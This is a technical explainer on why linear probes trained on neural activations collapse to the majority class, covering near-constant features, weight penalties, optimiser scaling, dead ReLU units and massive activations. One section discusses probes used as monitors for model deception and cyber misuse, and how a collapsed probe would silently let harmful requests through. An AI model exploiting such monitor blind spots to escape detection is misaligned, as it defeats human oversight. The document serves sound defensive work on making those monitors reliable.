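# Linear probes that predict only the majority class: causes, misleading scores and diagnostics

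## What is a linear probe, and what does it mean for one to collapse to the majority class?

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to test what they encode. A network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Nobody can tell by looking at these numbers whether the input was an ungrammatical sentence or a harmful request. So the researcher collects the vectors for many inputs, labels each one for the property of interest, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the vector alone. If the classifier does well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the vectors carry information about the property.

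A trained linear probe has collapsed to the majority class when it predicts the most common label for every input, or nearly every input. Its predictions then contain little or no information about individual inputs, although some of the usual scores may still look good.

Researchers were already training classifiers on word embeddings in 2015, according to Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers*. The name "probe" and the standard formulation come from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers in image-recognition networks, and compared these probes to thermometers placed at different points in the model. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, probe error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed.

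A probe is meant to measure a network without changing it, so Alain and Bengio kept the probes' training from altering the network. If the network is already trained, the researcher can run every input through it once, save the activations to disk and train the probe on the saved files. This was also much faster, at about 6,000 examples per second instead of 100. The saved activations are called a frozen representation because the network's weights stay fixed while only the probe's parameters are trained.

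Alain and Bengio concluded that linear probes measure linear separability, which is how well a weighted sum of the activations separates the classes, rather than how much information a layer contains. A later layer is computed from earlier ones, so it cannot contain more information about the input than they do, yet probes on later layers usually score better. A layer can also contain a property in a form that no weighted sum picks out.

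### From activations to a label

Suppose there are two classes, negative (y = 0) and positive (y = 1), and let x be the activation vector for one input. The probe has a weight for each entry of x, collected in a vector w, and a single further number b, the intercept. Its output is a probability that the input is positive:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The raw score w·x + b is the logit, the logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p). Only w·x depends on the input, so if w·x is the same for every input, p is too.

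Training consists in choosing w and b to make the cross-entropy loss small over N labelled examples:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

The loss for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the true label. An output of p = 0.07 gives a loss of 0.07 if the example is negative and 2.66 if it is positive, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The loss is convex in w and b, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best value. A shallow probe, which has one small hidden layer between the activations and the output, does not have this guarantee.

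With K classes, each class k has its own weights and intercept, and the softmax function takes the place of the sigmoid:

pₖ = exp(wₖ·x + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

The loss is again the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, and the probe predicts the class with the largest pₖ. For K = 2, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid formula, with w equal to the difference between the two weight vectors.

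*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), a study of frozen language models, adds a penalty on large weights to the loss and limits the optimiser to 200 iterations. It also standardises each feature by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. The study trains a separate probe for every layer, task, condition and data split, so one bad fit could easily go unnoticed.

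To turn the probability into a label, the researcher sets a decision threshold and labels every example above it positive and the rest negative. The threshold is conventionally 0.5, which corresponds to a logit of zero. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), for example, scores chains of reasoning by their predicted correctness and counts an incorrect one as missed when its score is 0.5 or more. But the threshold is not part of the loss, and it need not be 0.5. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) choose it on a separate validation set by minimising a weighted combination of false alarms and misses.

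### A collapsed probe on 1,000 items

A class's prevalence is the share of examples that belong to it. In a test set of 930 negative and 70 positive examples, the positive class has a prevalence of 7%. Such imbalance is normal when the property of interest is rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) consider a developer who has many examples of a model behaving well but only a few verified examples of it misbehaving. They train some of their probes on one to ten positives and 1,750 negatives.

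A confusion matrix counts the test items by true label and predicted label. For a probe that has collapsed completely it looks like this:

| | Predicted negative | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 930 (true negatives) | 0 (false positives) |
| Truly positive | 70 (false negatives) | 0 (true positives) |

The right-hand column is empty. The probe misses every positive and gets 930 answers right only because most items are negative.

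Imbalance alone does not explain this. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that with one to ten positive examples, adding the many negatives worked better on average than cutting the negatives down to match, though their linear probes used a weighted loss, in which the rare class counts for as much as the common one. Imbalance determines which label a failed probe falls back on, but at least four different causes of failure can produce the table above.

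### Four causes of the same table

*The inputs are constant.* If every activation vector is the same, w·x + b is a single number, and all 1,000 items must fall on the same side of the threshold. The best the probe can then do is to report the class frequencies, a result known as the intercept-only solution. Real activations are seldom exactly constant, but they can come close. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, took the final internal state of Mamba, a language model that compresses everything it has read into a running state, and measured how alike the states were for different sentences. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in exactly the same direction, was 0.9999. They then trained a shallow probe on these states to tell acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones. After ten passes through the training data it labelled all 1,043 validation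 sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not. (The majority class here is the positive one, so the empty column is on the left.)

Wagh and Singh attribute the collapse to the near-constant input, but their own results make this less certain. The same kind of state vector from the same network gave 79.0% accuracy on a sentiment benchmark whose two classes are about equal in size, where a probe with truly constant input would have scored about 50%. Although this was a single run, it suggests that the vectors differed enough to be of some use, and that something else may have contributed to the failure on acceptability.

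*The inputs carry the signal, but the trained probe does not use it.* Some setting of w and b would separate the classes reasonably well, but training did not reach it. Perhaps the useful features were on so small a scale that the optimiser barely moved their weights, or the penalty on large weights was too strong. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar case. For a rare cell type, the classifier head of a model called Geneformer had an F1 score of 0.000 under all six loss functions, which means that it never correctly identified a cell of that type. (F1 combines the share of a class that the classifier finds with the share of its detections that are right.) A separate linear probe with balanced class weights, fitted to embeddings from the same model, reached 0.175. That score is poor, with many false alarms, and the probe was trained and tested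 on different parts of the same test set. But it is above zero, so there was some signal that the head had failed to use.

*The probe ranks the examples well, but no score crosses the threshold.* The probe's weights can be fine in this case. With 70 positives and 930 negatives, the odds that an item is positive are 70/930, or about 0.075, before looking at its activations. Suppose a certain pattern in the activations is ten times as common among positives as among negatives. For an item that shows it, the odds rise to about 0.75 and the probability to 0.43. The probe has used this strong evidence correctly, but it still labels the item "negative" because the probability is below 0.5. To exceed 0.5, the pattern would have to be more than 13 times as common among positives. If no item has evidence that strong, the confusion matrix is the same as a collapsed probe's, even though almost all the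 positives may be at the top of the ranking. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes for a model's decision to speak up in a conversation, warns for a similar reason that accuracy can understate what a representation contains when one class is rare. Its main score depends only on the ranking.

A probe's inputs can vary without carrying any signal about the label. For example, a probe might be trained on a language model's activations on a thousand emails to predict whether each sender was born on a Tuesday. The activations differ considerably between emails, but none of the differences are related to the label. A well-trained probe should therefore predict the class frequencies for every email, and its negative result would be correct.

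The amount of variation among inputs therefore doesn't prove whether they carry a usable signal. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) reports evidence of this in a related setting, where a small network turns a graph into an input vector for a language model. One design change kept the vectors for different graphs distinct, but performance was 57.76, slightly below the 58.8 from always giving the most common answer. In other configurations, the vectors were nearly identical, but the system still responded to the remaining differences.

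### Why the failure is silent

Any of the four causes can occur without triggering an error or warning. Training finishes and returns a set of weights. If the inputs really are constant, the collapsed probe is the exact minimum of the loss, so a convergence check will pass.

The loss also falls. Suppose the training data have the same 7% prevalence as the test set. A probe whose parameters all start at zero outputs 0.5 for every example, which gives a loss of 0.693. Once the intercept has moved the output to 0.07 for every example, the loss is 0.254. This drop of nearly two thirds looks like learning on a training curve, though the activations contributed nothing to it. Alain and Bengio saw a similar problem in a network they probed, which was very deep and had a connection that bypassed its first half. The network trained successfully, but they found with their probes that no useful signal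 was passing through the bypassed half.

Researchers have to check specifically for a collapse, and some studies do. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a confusion matrix and two scores suited to unequal classes to show that its probe is not defaulting to the label "wrong".

Without such a check, researchers are likely to read the result as a fact about the network. Belinkov notes that they commonly take low probing performance to mean that the representation lacks the property or that the property isn't usable, and he quotes earlier papers that draw this inference outright. *Representation in large language models* (2025) holds that if every attempted probe fails, this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent. But this assumes that the probes would have found the information if it were there, and a probe whose training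 went wrong does not meet that condition.

A low score can mislead even when the probe is sound, because the data may limit how well any method can do. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) probed a small transformer for a statistical quantity and found that the share of variance explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The most that any method could have explained also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so relative to that maximum the representation was about as good as before.

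### Why a wrong negative matters

A well-known negative result that was later revised concerns OthelloGPT, a network trained only to predict legal moves in Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that linear probes did poorly at recovering the colour of the disc on each square, and that probes with a hidden layer did much better. This suggested that the network represents the board non-linearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then relabelled the squares. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", linear probes on the same network levelled off at about 75% accuracy. With "mine", "yours" and "empty", defined relative to the player whose turn it was, they reached 99.6%. Neither set of probes had collapsed, since always guessing the likeliest colour for each square gave only 61.8%, but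 the case shows how much a conclusion about a network can depend on how the probe's labels are defined.

Engineers also use probes to decide what to fix. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) sorts a model's wrong answers about traffic scenes into two kinds. A failure is "perceptual" if linear probes cannot find the relevant fact in the model's activations, and "cognitive" if they can. The paper uses "absent" to mean only that a fact is "not linearly encoded". If the probe itself was faulty, a cognitive failure would look perceptual, and engineers might then try to improve a vision system that already worked.

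A collapsed probe does more direct harm when it is used for monitoring. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested probes as detectors of deception because a model's outputs may look harmless while its internal reasoning is not. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) applies probes to every token as a model writes, so that a system can step in before a harmful answer is complete. Work by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google has deployed against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. If the 70 positives in the test set of 1,000 were harmful requests, a monitor built on the collapsed probe would let all of them through. Its operator would see no alerts, which is also what a working monitor would show if every request were harmless.

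## Why do near-constant features leave a probe with only the class frequencies?

When a probe's inputs barely vary, its weights must be very large to have any effect. Training can still fit the intercept as usual, but the intercept alone can only capture how common each class is. Whether the weights grow large enough depends on how little the inputs vary, how strongly training penalises large weights, and how long training runs.

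### Exactly constant inputs

If every activation vector equals the same vector c, the weights only add a constant to the intercept. Even if the probe has thousands of parameters, training can adjust only one number, β = w·c + b.

Let π be the prevalence of the positive class in the training data, and let p = sigmoid(β). The cross-entropy loss becomes

L(β) = −π ln p − (1 − π) ln(1 − p)

and its derivative with respect to β is p − π. This is zero only when p = π, and the second derivative, p(1 − p), is always positive, so the best constant prediction is the prevalence itself. The logit is then ln(π / (1 − π)), and the loss is

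H = −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π)

which is the entropy of the labels. Entropy here measures how uncertain someone would be about a label if they knew only the class frequencies.

When 7% of the training labels are positive, as in the running example, the logit is ln(0.07/0.93) = −2.59 and the loss equals the label entropy, 0.254 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural). With K classes, the softmax outputs equal the class frequencies and the loss is again the label entropy, which is 2.30 nats for ten equally common classes.

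An intercept-only solution can have nonzero weights. If all parameters start at zero, gradient descent on a constant input c updates w and b together and ends with w = b·c, which can be a long vector if c is long. A penalty on w would remove it. Large weights therefore don't prove that a probe uses its inputs. An average predicted probability of 0.07 doesn't prove collapse either, because any converged logistic regression with an unpenalised intercept matches the training prevalence on average.

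### Nearly constant inputs and the penalty on weights

Now let the activations vary a little, so that x = c + s·z, where z has a standard deviation of about one within each class and s is small. The logit is

w·x + b = (s·w)·z + (w·c + b)

Predictions depend on v = s·w, the change in the logit when an example moves by one standard deviation.

If there is no penalty and training runs to the minimum, s doesn't affect the predictions, because the weights become 1/s times larger. Small variation therefore leads to collapse only when something keeps the weights small.

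An L2 penalty does exactly that. It adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, and since w = v/s,

(λ/2)‖w‖² = (λ / 2s²)‖v‖²

A penalty of λ on features of scale s has the same effect as a penalty of λ/s² on features of unit scale, so shrinking the features by a factor of 100 makes the penalty effectively 10,000 times stronger.

The penalty usually doesn't apply to the intercept. According to *Linear Models*, the user guide to the widely used Python library scikit-learn, only one of its six solvers for logistic regression penalises the intercept, which the guide marks as "bad". Even that solver would do little harm here, because the intercept acts on a constant input of 1. With the penalty used below, the constant prediction would rise only from 0.070 to 0.073.

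Scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* applies a penalty by default, so researchers can use one without choosing to. Its strength depends on a parameter C, and for n equally weighted examples λ = 1/(nC). With the default C = 1 and n = 1,000, λ is 0.001. (From version 1.10, alpha = 1/C replaces C, which leaves the default penalty unchanged.) *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* fits its linear probes in scikit-learn with C = 1, but its formula omits the division by n. Taken literally, the formula would imply λ = 1, which is a thousand times too strong for a training set of 1,000.

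Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, 70 of them positive, and one feature carries the signal. The feature's standard deviation within each class is s = 0.01, and the class means are three standard deviations apart, which is a strong signal. If the feature is normally distributed within each class, the best possible linear probe would find about 52 of the 70 positives in the test set, with about 8 false positives.

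With scikit-learn's default, the penalty strength on the rescaled feature is 0.001/0.01² = 10. Near the intercept-only solution, increasing its weight v lowers the loss at a rate of π(1 − π) × 3 = 0.195, while the penalty grows at a rate of 10v. The two rates are equal at v ≈ 0.195/10, or about 0.02, so the logit moves by 0.02 per standard deviation. It must rise by 2.59 to cross the threshold, which would require an item about 130 standard deviations above the average. The probe gives a typical positive a probability of 0.074 and a typical negative 0.070, so it labels all 1,000 test items negative. Its training loss is 0.250, barely below the 0.254 of the intercept-only solution.

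This probe still uses its input slightly. Its weight has the right sign, so positives tend to get higher scores than negatives, but the differences are too small.

If the classes were equally common, the same feature and penalty would cause no visible failure. The intercept would put the average item on the threshold, so even a tiny weight would push most items to the correct side, and accuracy in this example would be about 93%. This may help explain why Wagh and Singh's near-constant Mamba states were of some use on balanced sentiment data but not on acceptability. About 69% of the acceptability validation sentences were acceptable. A constant prediction at that rate has a logit of 0.81, so the features would have to lower the logit by more than that before the probe labelled a sentence unacceptable.

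The calculation also assumes that a single feature carries the signal. The result depends on the distance between the class means over the whole activation vector, and small gaps in many features can add up. If 1,000 features each had the gap of 0.03 used here, the class means would be about 0.95 apart, and the default penalty would no longer keep the positives below the threshold. Language models have activation vectors with thousands of entries, so small values in each entry do not necessarily make a probe fail.

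### Gradient descent without a penalty

Even without a penalty, a probe can predict only the class frequencies if training stops too soon. Suppose the researcher subtracts the feature's mean, starts all parameters at zero and uses plain gradient descent with step size η. Each step changes the intercept by η(π − p̄), where π is the frequency of the positive class and p̄ is the average predicted probability. Near the solution, each step closes a fraction η·π(1 − π) = η·0.065 of the remaining gap, so the intercept settles on a timescale of 1/(η·0.065) steps, or about 150 steps for η = 0.1.

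The weight is slower for two reasons. Its gradient is proportional to the feature, which is of size s, so each step is scaled by s. The weight is then multiplied by the same feature to produce the logit, which scales its effect by s again. The weight's effect on predictions therefore takes 1/s² times as long to develop, or about 1.5 million steps instead of 150 when s = 0.01.

| Steps | Average predicted probability | Logit change per standard deviation | Training loss |
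|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 135 | 0.12 | 0.0003 | 0.267 |
| 400 | 0.076 | 0.0008 | 0.254 |
| 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.02 | 0.250 |

The loss flattens by step 400, which would be a natural place to stop. Even after 10,000 steps, the probe has only the tiny weight that scikit-learn's default penalty would have allowed. The two match because, while the weights are still small, stopping after t steps at learning rate η has about the same effect as a penalty of λ = 1/(ηt), which here is 1/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.001.

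Automatic stopping rules can fail in the same way. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) stops training a linear probe when the validation loss has stayed above its lowest value for more than three passes through the data, or after 50 passes at most. This rule is reasonable while the loss is falling noticeably, but on a stretch as flat as the one in the table, small random rises can trigger it. A solver that stops when the gradient is small has a similar weakness. At the intercept-only solution, the gradient for the weight is 0.195·s, which is less than scikit-learn's default tolerance of 0.0001 once s is below about 0.0005. A solver that applies this tolerance to the gradient can then report success without having used the feature.

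Many researchers train probes with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. This removes one factor of s, since a small gradient no longer means a small step. But the weight still has to become 1/s times larger, and Adam moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) trains linear probes with Adam for 100 passes, in batches of 256 and with a learning rate of 0.0003. On a training set of 1,000 examples, the same recipe would take 400 steps, and no parameter could move much further than 0.12. The feature in the example would then shift the logit by about 0.001 per standard deviation. The intercept would stop near −0.12 instead of reaching −2.59, which would give a probability of 0.47, and the probe would still label every item negative.

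That paper also trains five probes per network from different random seeds and averages them. Averaging reduces noise, but it would not reveal this kind of collapse, because all five probes would drift towards the same constant prediction.

### Shallow probes

Adding a hidden layer to a linear probe cannot help if the inputs are exactly constant. The hidden layer maps the constant input c to the same hidden vector for every example, so the output is still always the same number.

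A shallow probe has the same problem with nearly constant inputs, though in a milder form. A small difference between two inputs passes through both layers, so the product of the layers' weights has to be about 1/s times larger than usual, but the two layers can share this increase. If the L2 penalty applies to both layers, the smallest penalty for a logit change of v per standard deviation is λ|v|/s, compared with λv²/(2s²) for a linear probe.

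In the worked example, the shallow probe's penalty pulls the weights toward zero with a constant force of λ/s = 0.1. The loss pushes them away from zero with a force of 0.195, so the weights grow and the shallow probe, unlike the linear one, predicts more than the class frequencies. If s is halved to 0.005, the penalty's force rises to 0.2, which is greater than the loss's, and the shallow probe does best by ignoring the feature completely. The extra layer therefore lets the probe use features with a smaller s, but the probe still fails when s is small enough.

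Training speed also depends on the scale of the features. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) gives exact formulas for how linear networks learn with squared-error loss. A one-layer network learns each pattern in the data at a speed that depends on the variance of the inputs. With two layers and small starting weights, the speed depends on the correlation between inputs and outputs. Multiplying the inputs by s multiplies the variance by s² but the correlation only by s. For s = 0.01, the one-layer network is therefore about 10,000 times slower than it would be on unit-scale features, and the two-layer network is about 100 times slower.

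Even a hundredfold slowdown can keep a probe from learning more than the class frequencies before training ends. The shallow probe in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* trains for a fixed 20 passes in batches of 64, which would be 320 steps on 1,000 examples. That may be plenty for standardised features but far too few for features a hundredth of the size.

A shallow probe that has hardly trained may favour a class other than the majority. Its weights start at random values, and a random network gives nearly the same output for all near-constant inputs. Untrained networks can also favour one class when their inputs vary. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) proves that a network's structure and the preprocessing of its data can lead it to assign every input to one class before training begins. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) found that a strong initial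 bias makes the accuracies of different classes diverge early in training. In networks with the common ReLU activation, the bias grows with depth, so it should be modest in a probe with one hidden layer unless the inputs are nearly constant.

The loss function also affects how quickly training corrects the initial preference. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, found that with two losses designed to tolerate wrong labels, training can become unable to move away from that preference.

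### Networks that learn the class frequencies first

Networks trained on widely varying inputs also tend to pass through a stage that resembles the intercept-only solution. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022) trained a network on two classes in a ratio of 60 to 1. Within the first pass through the data, it labelled the whole majority class correctly and almost none of the minority class. Its accuracy on the minority class improved only later.

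They explain this by splitting the gradient into one part for each class. A step of gradient descent lowers the loss of both classes only if

1 + C·cos α > 0

where α is the angle between the two parts and C is the length of the other class's part divided by the length of the part for the class in question. (This C has nothing to do with scikit-learn's.) Early in training, C for the minority class is roughly the imbalance ratio. If the two parts point in even moderately opposed directions, the majority class wins and the minority class gets worse.

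In the extreme case of constant inputs, every positive example pushes the logit up and every negative example pushes it down, so the gradients from the two classes point in exactly opposite directions (cos α = −1). In the running example, the gradient from the negatives is 13 times as large at the start. As the probe moves to the class frequencies, the average loss on the positives rises from 0.693 to 2.66, while the loss over all examples falls. The probe stops at p = 0.07, where the two gradients cancel.

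Francazi and colleagues also study a version of gradient descent that gives both classes' parts of the gradient the same length at every step. It removes the early drop in their experiment, but their guarantee excludes the case cos α = −1, where the two parts point in opposite directions. This is the case on constant inputs, so the two parts would cancel and a probe that started at 0.5 would stay there. Correcting for imbalance this way, or with class weights in the loss, only changes which constant the probe outputs.

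Imbalance cannot be the whole explanation for the early stage. Rubruck and colleagues studied the optimal constant solution, the best prediction that ignores the input. For the cross-entropy loss, this is the intercept-only solution. They treat the intercept as a feature that equals 1 for every example, and prove that, under certain symmetry conditions on the data, a linear network with such a feature learns the average output faster than anything else. This can happen even when the intercept starts at zero. In the example above, this constant feature is 100 times larger than the spread of the feature that carries the signal, which also helps explain why the probe learns the intercept so much faster than the signal.

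Their image-recognition networks went through the same early stage on standard datasets, as did human volunteers who spent three days learning which plants belonged to which planets. The stage was temporary in the networks. A probe stays in it only if a penalty keeps its weights small or training ends before they grow.

Removing the intercept would not reliably stop a probe from predicting only the class frequencies. Rubruck and colleagues trained image networks without any intercepts on handwritten digits, and the networks still went through an early stage of giving the same output for every image. This stage disappeared when they placed each class of digit in its own separate part of a larger image, so that images from different classes had nothing in common. Features shared across inputs can act as an intercept, and near-constant activations are almost entirely shared.

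Probes trained without labels can fail in a related way. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) takes two versions of each statement, one marked true and the other false, and trains a probe to give them confident probabilities that add up to one. The two versions differ by a single token, which shifts the activations in the same direction for every statement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that, on a set of true and false statements, this shift was typically 1.7 times as large as the variation between statements. A probe can satisfy CCS by detecting only which token is present and giving every statement a probability near 1 for one version and near 0 for the other.

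The useless CCS probe has a lower training loss (about 0.0001) than a probe that tracks truth (about 0.01), so choosing the run with the lowest loss selects the wrong probe. Training loss is a better guide when probes are trained on labels with cross-entropy, because a probe that ignores its input cannot achieve a loss below the label entropy.

### Trained networks that fall back on a constant

A network that has learned to use its inputs can still make nearly constant predictions on data unlike its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on unfamiliar data, such as rotated digits or sketches of familiar objects. The more the test data differed from the training data, the closer the predictions tended to come to the optimal constant solution, which is the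 single prediction that minimizes average training loss when the input is ignored. Exceptions included images deliberately altered to fool the network.

They traced this to the later layers. Unusual inputs produced features that lay largely outside the directions the weights respond to, so the input-dependent part of the signal shrank from layer to layer and the networks' intercepts came to dominate the output. When they set the features at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the class frequencies. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) discusses this result and argues that such a fallback can be more dangerous than predictions that grow without limit, because a plausible constant arouses less suspicion.

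A linear probe could fail in a similar way if it were trained on activations that varied normally and then used on activations that had shrunk towards their training mean. But its constant prediction would probably not be the prevalence, because the intercept of a probe with useful weights is fitted together with those weights. In the worked example, the best probe without a penalty has a logit of −6.46 at the training mean, far below the −2.59 that corresponds to the prevalence of 0.07, because an average item is much more like a negative than a positive. If every test item's activations were at that mean, the probe would give each item a probability of about 0.0016 and label all of them negative.

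## How does poor scaling stop a probe from using a signal that is there?

A probe can miss a feature that varies widely and separates the classes well if other features are much larger or lie far from zero. A training step small enough for those features is far too small for the useful one. This can happen even when the useful feature has an ordinary size, unlike the tiny one in the last section's example.

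### A feature with a mean of 100

As before, there are 1,000 training examples, 70 of them positive, but here the probe has two features. Feature A is unrelated to the label and has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1. Feature B is the useful feature from the last section on an ordinary scale, with an overall mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Its class means are still three standard deviations apart, so the best linear probe on B alone would again find about 52 of the 70 test positives.

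A is close to 100 for every example, so it acts as a second, much stronger intercept, and changing its weight by 0.01 moves every logit by about 1. Gradient descent depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the slope changes as a weight moves. At the intercept-only solution, the curvature for a feature x is π(1 − π) times the average of x². That is about 0.065 for B (slightly more when its variance includes the gap between the classes) and about 650 for A.

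Near a minimum, a step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error in a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh. If ηh is greater than 2, the error grows with every step. *On the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate and convergence rate* (2020) uses the same condition for logistic regression with several classes. Here it gives

η < 2/650 ≈ 0.003

The gradient for B's weight starts at 0.195, and the best value of that weight is 3. Even if the gradient stayed at 0.195, the weight would need 3/(0.003 × 0.195), or about 5,000 steps, to reach 3. The gradient shrinks during training, so it would take even longer. After 1,000 steps the weight is only about 0.5. An item would then have to lie almost six standard deviations above the average negative to get a positive label, but the average positive lies only three above, so the probe labels nearly all 1,000 test items negative.

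A larger learning rate makes the problem worse. Curvature is higher at the start, when all weights are zero, and the largest stable learning rate there is about 0.0008. Even a run at 0.003 therefore begins by pushing every logit to about −13 and takes several steps to recover. At 0.01, the part of the logit that all items share never settles. Early in the run, it drops far below zero, climbs back by about 7 per step, and drops again. The probe labels everything negative on most steps and everything positive on some, so the final predictions depend on when training stops.

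Subtracting A's training mean removes the problem. The largest curvature falls to about 0.1, a learning rate of 1 becomes safe, and at its initial pace B's weight would reach 3 in about 15 steps. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2018) explains that the number of steps depends on the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Centring reduces this ratio from about 100 million to 1.6 in this example. *Preconditioning for Accelerated Gradient Descent Optimization and Regularization* (2024) also treats normalising inputs as a way to improve the condition number.

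The largest and smallest curvatures differ by a factor of 100 million, more than the 10,000 between the two curvatures above, because the smallest belongs to A's own variation. To use that variation, the probe must lower the intercept by 100 for every unit it adds to A's weight, and gradient descent makes this combined change extremely slowly. An offset therefore slows learning from the feature that has it even more than learning from the other features. If A carried the signal instead of B, training at a learning rate of 0.003 would need about 50 million steps.

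Centring is enough here only because A and B have similar spreads. If A had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, the limit on the learning rate would again be about 0.003, and the researcher would have to divide by the standard deviation as well.

### How the optimiser matters

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches, has the same limit as plain gradient descent, with added noise. A cautious learning rate makes training even slower. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) proves that the loss falls at every step if the learning rate is 2 divided by the squared length of the longest input. In the example, that rate is about 0.0002, and B's weight would need around 80,000 steps.

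Adam copes well with a feature whose spread is 100 times larger than the others'. It copes less well with an offset, because it rescales each parameter's step separately, while A's weight and the intercept have to move together. If A carried the signal, its best weight would be 3 and the intercept would have to reach about −306. At a learning rate of 0.001, Adam would need some 300,000 steps to take it there. (In a real probe, other features with large means can supply part of this correction.)

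L-BFGS, the default solver in scikit-learn, estimates the curvature of the loss from its last few steps and moves further where the loss is flat. This should work well with only three parameters. But when there are thousands of features on many different scales, those steps describe the curvature in only a few directions, and the solver can reach its iteration limit (100 by default) while the useful weights are still small. Scikit-learn then prints a warning that suggests scaling the data, but the warning is easy to miss in the output of a script that fits hundreds of probes.

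Some recent studies do much more to ensure that their probes converge. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) standardises its activations and allows 2,000 iterations. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, 2026) checks convergence directly for one set of logistic-regression probes by requiring the largest entry of the gradient to be below 0.00001. All 840 candidate fits met this condition.

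An offset can also make a harmless setting damaging. Liblinear, the scikit-learn solver that penalises the intercept, would have done little harm in the last section's example, but it does real harm if A is the probe's only feature and carries the signal. With the default penalty, an intercept of −306 would add about 47 to a loss that can fall by at most 0.25, so the solver will not return it. Instead, it makes the logits negative by giving A a slightly negative weight, about −0.006, and the probe then ranks the positives below the negatives. *HalluTracer* (2026), which probes language models for truthfulness, also uses liblinear, but it standardises the activations first, which keeps the intercept small.

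### Hidden units that are off for every input

A shallow probe can fail in a further way if its hidden layer uses the ReLU activation. Each hidden unit computes

h = max(0, u·x + c)

with its own weights u and bias c. When u·x + c is negative, the unit outputs zero and its gradient is zero too. If this happens for every training example, u and c stop changing. In a full network, changes in earlier layers might switch such a unit on again, but a probe's inputs are frozen, so gradient descent alone will not revive it. If all hidden units are off for every input, the probe's output is just its final intercept, and training moves that intercept to the class frequencies.

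A feature whose mean is far from zero makes this more likely. Suppose a probe has 1,000 input features and 256 hidden units with PyTorch's default starting weights. One feature has a mean of 100, and the others have a mean of zero and unit variance. The large feature shifts each unit's sum by up to 3.2 in either direction, while the other 999 together vary it by only about 0.6. Most units therefore start either on for nearly every input or off for nearly every input.

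The chance that all 256 units start switched off is negligible, so the layer switches off only through bad training steps. Most labels are negative, so the first step pushes down the units that raise the logit. With a learning rate of 0.01, that step can lower a unit's sum by as much as 2.7, enough to turn many of them off. If the output then overshoots, the correction pushes down the units that lower the logit. At higher learning rates, a few such swings can switch off the whole layer.

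Units that are active for every input cause a less noticeable loss of expressive power. They compute only weighted sums, so a shallow probe made of them can represent only functions that a linear probe can also represent.

Standardised inputs make each unit's sum vary around a value near zero, so a typical unit starts on for some inputs and off for others. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) standardises the inputs of its ReLU probes. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026), a study of networks for electrical brain recordings (EEG), uses a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero as an ordinary ReLU does. A unit with a negative sum therefore still has a small gradient and can recover.

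### Massive activations in language models

Offsets of 100 or more occur in language models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) examined many models for "massive activations". Under the definition it adopted, a model has these if its largest activation exceeds 100 in size and is at least 1,000 times the median. According to the earlier work it builds on, they occur in a few fixed dimensions and on a few kinds of token, such as the first token, punctuation, and words like "and" or "of".

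The values of massive activations hardly depend on the input. In LLaMA-2-7B, replacing them with their average left the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, unchanged at 5.13 on one dataset. Setting them to zero raised it to almost 9,000. The model needs these values, but they carry very little information about any particular text. Some models depend on them much less, and Owen and colleagues found none in OLMo-2-1124-7B.

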